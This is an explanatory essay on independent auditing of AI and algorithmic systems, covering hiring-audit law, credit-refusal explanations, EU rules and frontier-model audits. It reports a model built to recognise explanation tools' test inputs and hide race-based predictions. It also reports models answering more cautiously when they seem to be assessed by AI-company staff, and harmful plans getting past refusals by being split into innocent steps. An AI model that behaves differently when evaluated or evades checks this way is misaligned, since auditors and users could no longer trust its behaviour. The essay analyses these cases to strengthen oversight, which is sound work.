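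Repeat checks are easier to do on algorithms than on factories. A second team can give the same version of a CV screener the same 3,000 pairs of CVs, while a factory's chimney emissions may have changed two weeks later. But auditors of algorithms often disagree about what to measure, as the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores showed, whereas the engineers in Gujarat agreed. Repeat checks therefore suit narrow requirements, such as a limit on how often a different first name changes the shortlist.

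The fall in pollution is harder to reproduce. Duflo and colleagues attribute it to plants expecting more reliable reports to reach the regulator, which could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. A vendor that faces no penalty for a bad audit result has much less reason to improve its product.

### Trust seals on websites

The lenient assessor in the opening example saw a representative mix of products, but the mix can be worse when certification is voluntary. Suppose all 200 defective systems apply, because their vendors need the reassurance most, but only half of the 800 sound ones do. The lenient assessor then passes 380 sound systems and 160 defective ones. About 30% of certified systems are defective, compared with 9% of the rest, so a buyer would do better to avoid certified systems.

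Something similar seems to have happened with the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and looked for spyware. Edelman disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

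| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy, among certified sites | Untrustworthy, among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and earned fees from the sites it certified. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and had a better result, but that result rests on only three untrustworthy sites, too few to rule out chance. Its strictness also limited how many sites it certified. It had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

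TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an earlier version circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those changes may well have helped users. The failure rate is weaker evidence, because nobody can judge it without knowing how many applicants deserved to fail. The same is true of the opening example, where the lenient assessor fails 8% of systems and the careful one 18%.

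The study overstates TRUSTe's fault in one respect. The seal covered privacy practices and placed no limits on spyware or the volume of email, so some sites failed on things TRUSTe had never promised to check. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Buyers of AI products can misread a management-system certificate in the same way. The lesson about who applies for certification matters most for voluntary schemes. A law requiring every vendor to get an audit removes that problem, but vendors can still choose a lenient auditor.

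### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results on a website and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

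The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the impact ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

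Suppose the CV screener shortlists 200 of an employer's 2,000 applicants, who for simplicity belong to four groups of equal size:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 60 | 12% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.83 |
| White women | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 500 | 40 | 8% | 0.67 |

The screener shortlists 11% of all men and 9% of all women, a ratio of 0.82. The ratio for Black and white applicants is also 0.82. Both would pass the four-fifths rule of thumb, but the ratio for Black women is 0.67, which appears only when sex and race are combined. The requirement to report these combinations is one of the law's strengths.

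Its weaknesses are larger. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts 0.67 has complied, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the tool picks people who do the job well. The city's rules bar auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the company still picks and pays the auditor. When the council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4, a critic quoted by Fortune (2021) said that late changes had weakened it so much that it effectively required employers only to meet existing civil rights law.

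Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other factors can conclude that it needs no audit.

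Most employers seem to have reached that conclusion. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, how many used no such tool, and how many had decided that theirs was exempt. Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and heard that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

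#### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, received two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

One reason was that complaints were misdirected. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of them never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. But a better hotline would have a limited effect, because rejected applicants rarely know there is anything to report.

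The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the agency had missed nearly all of them. In effect, the comptroller checked the agency's work as the visiting engineers had checked the work of Gujarat's auditors.

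This looks more like a lack of competence than a conflict of interest. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) told the city council that the agency was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. But the comptroller found that the agency had rarely consulted the city's technology office, whose expertise was available to it.

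The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the agency declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had identified.

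#### What has changed since

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the agency's commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's strategy is to enforce existing laws.

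New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and Hoodline describes a bill to create an office with its own complaint portal. These changes address the agency's lack of staff and skill, but they don't narrow the exemption that employers can grant themselves, which probably explains more of the missing audits. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) likewise concludes that the audit law seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

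### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none if a company uses it to deflect criticism. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, because the company claims credit without doing the work. For example, a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the Federal Trade Commission suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the period it covered. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so they are easier to pass than an audit against an outside standard.

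Two disputes over hiring software show how hard it can be to judge whether the label is fair. HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. It hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced in January 2021 that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It did not examine the facial analysis that had drawn most of the criticism.

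HireVue's announcement did name the product that ORCAA had examined. The company also said that it had stopped analysing faces because the benefit wasn't worth the concern it caused. ORCAA generally holds that an auditor should judge an algorithm in a particular context of use. That is a good reason to keep an audit narrow, but it doesn't justify a headline that sounds as if the audit covered the whole company.

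The other vendor, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. A team led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University examined its code and reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the software correctly carried out the company's own check against the four-fifths rule. Critics pointed out that pymetrics had paid for the audit, that its employees were co-authors of the paper, and that nobody had checked whether the games measured anything an employer needs.

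The paper disclosed both the payment and the joint authorship. The company's staff described the product, and the university team carried out the audit under an agreement that allowed it to publish bad results. This is a much better audit than most, because outsiders can read what the team did and judge the conflict. The auditors set out to check pymetrics's claims about fairness and did not vouch for games as a way to hire people, so an employer that took the audit as proof that the product finds good workers would be mistaken.

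An independent auditor can write a harsh report and change very little. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by a former American Civil Liberties Union official and a partner at an outside law firm. Their final report in 2020 described some of the company's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of the report's proposals, but not all of them, and was not obliged to adopt any. Buyers should therefore compare what a vendor advertises about an audit with the audit's stated scope, and ask what the vendor changed as a result.

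### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals removes some of the audited company's influence or raises the standard of the auditors:

| Remedy | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The vendor can't pick a lenient auditor | The chosen auditor may not know the field |
| Pooled or public funding | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the client | The fee may be too low for proper work |
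| Repeat checks on a sample | Someone may catch a false pass, whatever caused it | A second team needs the same access and the same version |
| Registers and licences | An authority can remove bad auditors | Nobody is removed if nobody checks the reports |
| Professional qualifications | Auditors know how to do the work | A qualified auditor may still depend on the client |

Gujarat required its auditors to have licences and qualifications before the trial began, but they still sold false reports. Such requirements probably do little unless someone checks the auditors' work. They still have some use, because a regulator can't remove a bad auditor from a market that anyone may enter.

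Evidence from finance also supports changing who pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Legislators have been reluctant to make that change. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but companies continued to pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified for compulsory rotation of auditors, but it was not adopted. A smaller step is to make clients pay in advance, so that they can't withhold the fee after a bad result. New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to do this in 2008.

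Britain has started with qualifications. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the country's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies and was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it. The government considered certifying these firms. As Wiggin (2025) explains, it decided that the market was too young for general requirements about a firm's practices and skills, and chose to develop the profession first.

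BCS, the British professional body for computing, leads the work on professional standards. It says a consortium is drawing up a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, and working out what information they need from vendors. The framework may later support certification or registration for individuals. This work should make assessors more competent, but a voluntary code will do less about the conflict of interest, because assessors who ignore it may win more clients.

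The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. It proposes a federal clearinghouse for audits of AI systems that would accredit auditing firms, assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary, and support the market with fees from companies that opt in. It argues for supervised private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

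The strongest part of this plan is that the clearinghouse assigns the auditors. The weakest is that vendors choose whether to join, so one that expects to fail a strict audit can stay out and buy a more lenient one elsewhere. What happened with the strict privacy seal suggests that many would. The clearinghouse would work better if large buyers or insurers accepted only the audits it assigned, or if government purchasing rules allowed only those audits. It would also need repeat checks like Gujarat's, since an auditor who doesn't depend on the client may still do careless work.

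### Cost and the shortage of experts

Proper audits cost more. In Gujarat the new fee was nearly twice the old average price, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that the additional cost of doing the work was slightly higher than the rise in the fee. The old audits were cheap because auditors skipped the measurements, so only the plants benefited from the lower price.

Audits are a heavier burden for vendors with few customers. If a thorough audit of a CV screener costs $60,000, a vendor with 300 customers can recover it by charging each of them $200. A new vendor with five customers would have to charge each of them $12,000, and might give up. Funding audits from a pool that vendors pay into in proportion to their sales would avoid this, as would requiring less thorough audits for tools that affect few people or do little harm.

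The shortage of experts is a more serious objection. Wiggin reports that British assurance providers struggle to find staff with the right skills, and New York's experience shows what happens when a public body has to manage without them. Strict independence makes the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand a type of system have worked for a company that sells it. Random assignment is also difficult, because a specialist in hiring tests may know nothing about sepsis. The lottery would have to be limited to auditors qualified for the type of product being audited, and a small field may have only two or three.

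Part of the shortage may come from low pay and unattractive terms. Once the fee covered the work, more auditors volunteered for the Gujarat trial than it could use. But those auditors already had the necessary degrees and equipment, and training someone to inspect a large neural network takes years. Until there are more experts, it makes sense to use the strictest arrangements for the highest-stakes systems and let less specialised auditors run standard tests on the rest.

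An accreditation body could at least measure auditors' competence by giving them a mix of sound systems and systems with planted defects, then counting how many of each they passed. A certificate's value depends on those two pass rates. The test would have to use new defects each time, and auditors might take more care with it than with ordinary work, so unannounced repeat checks would still be needed.

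A large employer can get some of these benefits through its contract with the vendor. It can choose the auditor from a list of firms that do no other work for the vendor, pay the fee in advance and deduct it from the purchase price, and set the scope of the audit itself. It can also reserve the right to publish the findings and to have a second firm repeat some of the tests. But an employer isn't neutral either, since a bad result may expose it to lawsuits from applicants.

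## Telling the people affected

An applicant who has been refused a car loan learns nothing about their own case from an audit that found the bank's system sound. The bank can tell them three things: that an algorithm was involved, how it works in general, and why it produced this result for them. Someone who knows that an algorithm was involved can ask for a person to review the decision. A general description is most useful to people who have not applied yet, because it helps them judge whether it is worth applying. The refused applicant needs the reasons for their result to find a mistake in their file or decide whether to complain.

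### One refusal in three forms

The applicant scored 55 on the ten-line scorecard, which has a pass mark of 60. Suppose they lost 20 points for missing a payment in the past year and 10 for living in one of the listed postcodes. They also did not get the 15 points for three years with the same employer, because they have been in their job for only two.

| Form | What the bank writes | What the applicant can do with it |
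|---|---|---|
| Generic notice | "We assessed your application with an automated system. It did not meet our lending criteria." | Ask for reasons or a human review, or try another lender |
| Main reasons | "Recent missed payment. Length of employment. Area of residence." | Check each fact, dispute a wrong one, and ask a lawyer about the postcode |
| Smallest change | "We would have approved the loan if you had lived outside certain postcodes." | See that the postcode alone was enough to cause the refusal |

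If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant could learn this from the list of main reasons but not from the smallest change. However, the list doesn't show how much each reason counted.

Researchers call a statement of the last kind a counterfactual explanation. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a borrower who would have received the loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower. A person can act on that advice the same day, which would not be true of advice to move house to get a car loan.

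The "smallest" change also depends on how one measures it. A different postcode is the smallest change in points, but either a third year in the job or a clean payment record would also have been enough. Waiting a year is probably easiest for this applicant, and would meet both the job and payment requirements. A bank embarrassed by its postcode rule could truthfully mention only the job, so a buyer or regulator should ask for several changes rather than let the bank choose one.

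### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the principal reasons or say that the applicant has a right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the text of the rule on the website of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The generic notice above would therefore be unlawful unless the bank also told the applicant of the right to request reasons.

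The main-reasons notice would probably comply. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to name a change that would have reversed the refusal, or explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is therefore enough, and the applicant must guess that it was too short. But according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, the lender can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real one is missing.

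A lender that relied on another company's file about the applicant has a separate duty to name that company, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant then knows where to send a correction.

The duty to give reasons has survived two recent rollbacks. In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars on how the duty applied to complex algorithms and to the standard forms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents at once, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that it did not question the circulars' content in the withdrawal notice. The regulation and its official interpretation remained in force, so a lender still cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse for not explaining a decision, though it has less guidance on what a good explanation looks like.

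The other rollback matters more to someone whose refusal gives "area of residence" as a reason. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 "effectively eliminates disparate impact as a theory of liability" under the Act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, whatever the lender intended. Applicants can still learn that they were refused a loan because of their postcode, but they now have a weaker federal claim if postcode is acting as a proxy for race. On 29 October 2026, two groups sued to reverse the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents them.

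### The GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it did.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her information in which her credit standing looked very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's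 scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that she had a right to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that right. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That comes close to endorsing the counterfactual notice, although the Vienna court still had to decide her case.

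The ruling also narrows the trade-secret defence. Austrian law as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This could also expose a false explanation, because an official who has both the method and the letter can compare them, while the woman could only notice that the agency's account made no sense.

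The right has a large gap because it covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU narrowed this gap in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But the right still doesn't apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right's effectiveness for this reason, and describes the provision that preceded the GDPR's as a dead letter.

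### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR leaves out. *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets a person require the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies to most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and CV screening, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient might have no right to an explanation of a sepsis alert.

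A deployer could satisfy the wording without revealing much. An employer might answer that its software ranked the applicant 1,412th of 2,000 and that recruiters read the top 200. That describes the system's role quite well, but the applicant still doesn't know why their CV ranked so low. The courts would have to decide whether "main elements" includes the reasons for the ranking.

It is also unclear whether the right to an explanation has taken effect. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives that date as the start for everything the amending law did not postpone. The text of that law on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not mention Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But it does postpone the rules that classify a listed use as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and the right depends on that classification. A cautious deployer would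 answer requests now. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is assessing them is also postponed, so even if the right already applies, applicants may not be told that such a system is assessing them. The exemption for older, unchanged systems may weaken the right further, because it covers deployers as well as vendors.

Borrowers may do better under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the directive's language resembles the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what lenders must explain.

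### How software produces reasons

Anyone can read the reasons for a credit decision from a scorecard, but a lender that uses a large neural network needs a tool to produce them. Most of these tools work in one of two ways.

Feature attribution takes the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score and divides it among the inputs. A popular method called SHAP adds the applicant's inputs one at a time, in many different orders, and averages how much each one moves the score. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, scores them all, and fits a simple formula to the results. The inputs with the largest contributions become the reasons on the notice.

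Counterfactual tools search for a small set of changes that would reverse the decision. A designer usually has to exclude changes the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger, or the tool may suggest them.

Attribution depends heavily on the choice of reference. The official American interpretation lets lenders compare an applicant with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The following invented figures show three of the scorecard's ten rules:

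| Rule | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −20 | −4 | 16 | −10 | 10 |
| Three years in job | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Postcode | −10 | −2 | 8 | −1 | 9 |

If the bank lists two reasons, it will name the missed payment and either the job or the postcode, depending on the method. Both notices accurately describe the same model, but only the one with the postcode would prompt the applicant to ask about discrimination.

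### When the reasons disagree or are false

With complicated models, the reasons given also depend on the choice of explanation tool. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on four real datasets and found that they often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most. Data scientists told the team that they had no principled way to resolve such conflicts and tended to go with a favourite tool or whatever matched their intuition. A lender could likewise choose whichever tool gave the least troublesome reasons.

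A dishonest vendor can go further and build a model that hides its real basis from the tools used to explain it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone and concealed this from both tools. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which tend to look different from real ones. The program recognised the artificial cases and applied a harmless rule to them, so the tools reported that an irrelevant input had driven the predictions. Volkswagen's software similarly recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

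Rudin would avoid these problems by using an interpretable model. In the Consumer Reports interview *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models*, Stratyfy, a company that sells such models, also recommends them for lending.

A lender that keeps its complicated model can at least test the reasons it gives applicants. If a notice gives low income as a reason, someone can raise the income in a copy of the application and see whether the score changes. Counterfactuals, which tell applicants what changes would have led to approval, are especially easy to check by submitting the altered application. But the lender may retrain its model while an applicant spends a year following the advice, so it should say how long the advice will hold.

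### Trust and accurate trust

Companies often justify explanations by saying they build trust, which is a poor goal for a system that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. The officer accepts 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, and so makes 75 correct decisions. An explanation that persuades the officer to accept 76 right and 19 wrong recommendations raises trust, from 85 acceptances to 95, but adds only two correct decisions. With a more useful explanation, the officer might accept 74 right recommendations and only five wrong ones. The officer would then trust the system less, accepting 79 recommendations instead of 85, but would make 89 correct decisions.

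Explanations often fail to help people spot an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

Seeing a simple model's workings doesn't reliably help either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments that count against part of Rudin's argument. They asked 3,800 people in all to estimate what New York apartments had sold for, using a model based on either two facts or eight. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when it was right. When the model badly overpriced an odd apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the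 mistake less than those who could not. This disadvantage shrank in a later experiment when the screen drew attention to the apartment's unusual features, which supports the idea that people had too much to take in.

These participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and a credit manager who studies one model for months may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who can see a model's formula will notice its errors. Briefly telling them that a case is unusual may help more.

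The person affected by a decision may react differently from the person using the tool. René Kizilcec (2016) studied this in *How Much Information?*, an experiment with 103 online students whose classmates had marked their essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks to allow for harsh or careless markers. One group saw only the final grade, another also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the original marks and the calculation as well.

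The explanation made little difference to students who got about the grade they expected. Among those who got a lower grade, trust dropped if they saw only the grade, and the short explanation largely prevented the drop. Adding the original marks and the calculation removed that benefit. With so few students, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a refused borrower is in much the same position as a disappointed student. This doesn't mean the bank should withhold the details, because students who saw that classmates had given them higher marks may have had good reason to trust the algorithm less.

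### The penalty for disclosure

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma*, with participants who included students, managers and investors. People consistently had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. Students' trust in a professor, for example, was about 16% lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly or was compulsory, but it fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

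Most of these scenarios concerned people who used generative AI in their own work, so the figures may not apply to a bank's credit model, but lenders probably have the same incentive to stay silent. A lender that volunteers the information risks losing customers to a competitor that uses the same software and keeps quiet, and it may reasonably expect that nobody will find out if it keeps quiet too. This is a good argument for requiring every lender to give notice, because none could then gain an advantage by staying silent, even though each would still be penalized for disclosing.

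### Certification labels and who should award them

A certificate could reassure people who will never read an explanation, though it can't replace one. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. A label raised trust and willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. But *In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who already trusted the institution that issued them.

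Neither study could show that labels made trust more accurate, because neither gave participants both good and bad systems to tell apart. TRUSTe's old website seal showed that a label can raise trust in untrustworthy sites.

Since the issuer seems to matter, it is worth asking whom people would choose. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in Britain to rate their approval of one type of certifier on a seven-point scale:

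| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Government scored significantly higher than the two lowest-scoring certifiers, but not significantly higher than non-governmental organisations. It had an advantage over commercial certifiers in health and safety but not in finance, perhaps because Britons are used to private firms sharing in financial regulation. The differences are modest, and each participant rated only one certifier, so nobody had to choose between them.

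Support for checking algorithms at all looks much stronger. Hannover Messe, the German trade fair, reports a survey of 1,004 internet users in Germany in which 83% favoured such checks and 88% called independent testing essential for safety-critical systems such as power plants and lifts. The TÜV Association, whose members sell testing, commissioned the survey. A separate organisation, Forsa, did the polling, but it is easy to say yes when asked whether someone should check algorithms, especially if the question doesn't mention the cost.

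The most worrying result in the British study is that the two least popular options, a company certifying itself and an outside firm certifying it, received about the same approval. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, even though they had just read a description of the process. A label on a loan website should therefore name whoever did the checking and state whether it was the lender itself, since many customers won't think to ask.

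## Auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models

An assessor can test, inspect and certify a bank's loan program and still know very little about a general-purpose model inside it, because the assessor has no right to examine the company that built the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Their January 2026 proposal describes in detail how outsiders could audit the companies that build "frontier" models, which they define as general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the most capable ones.

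### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

The COMPAS score predicts only whether a defendant will reoffend, so assessors can at least compare its predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model may summarise a contract, advise someone about chest pain and write software for a hospital. Nobody can write a requirement covering all these uses that is as precise as a limit on how often changing a candidate's first name changes a shortlist. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, adds that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a model, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

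The products change quickly too. A company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools, or which of several models answers a question, without changing the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

A frontier model can do damage before its release, unlike a loan model, which harms nobody until a lender uses it. Staff may use the frontier model with fewer restrictions than customers will have, and a thief who copies its weights can run it without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

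Some of the most important evidence is also dangerous to publish. If an assessor finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, a full account of the test could help someone trying to develop one. Companies already withhold details of the chemical, biological and nuclear attacks they test for.

Finally, a model may behave differently depending on who seems to be assessing it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

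### The case against relying on publication

Brundage and colleagues argue that people cannot judge how far to trust a frontier company from public disclosures alone. Companies have good reasons to keep many relevant details confidential, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Companies' published claims about their own safety also deserve some scepticism, because other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that independent experts examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do.

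They think companies should publish more than they do now, and low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that companies could publish much more. But they expect confidential information to become more important, partly because companies may use their most dangerous models only internally, and partly because it is getting harder to tell from a model's final answer how the system produced it.

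An obvious weakness of the argument is that the public must trust the auditor instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report while boards, and in some cases regulators, get the full version. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several of their co-authors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to examine carefully their claims about what an audit can achieve, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

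### Why the audit should cover the whole company

An audit can reach a correct conclusion about one product and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere, perhaps in a staff tool or a version built for one customer.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the product no longer matches the one the auditor saw.
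- Each component is safe alone but not in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still carry out a harmful plan when other software breaks it into innocent-looking steps.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the model's weights are not.

To avoid these errors, they want auditors to consider a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. A company that can't account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be hiding a model from the auditor.

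The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. They report that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. They deliberately left out slow social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

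### The four AI Assurance Levels

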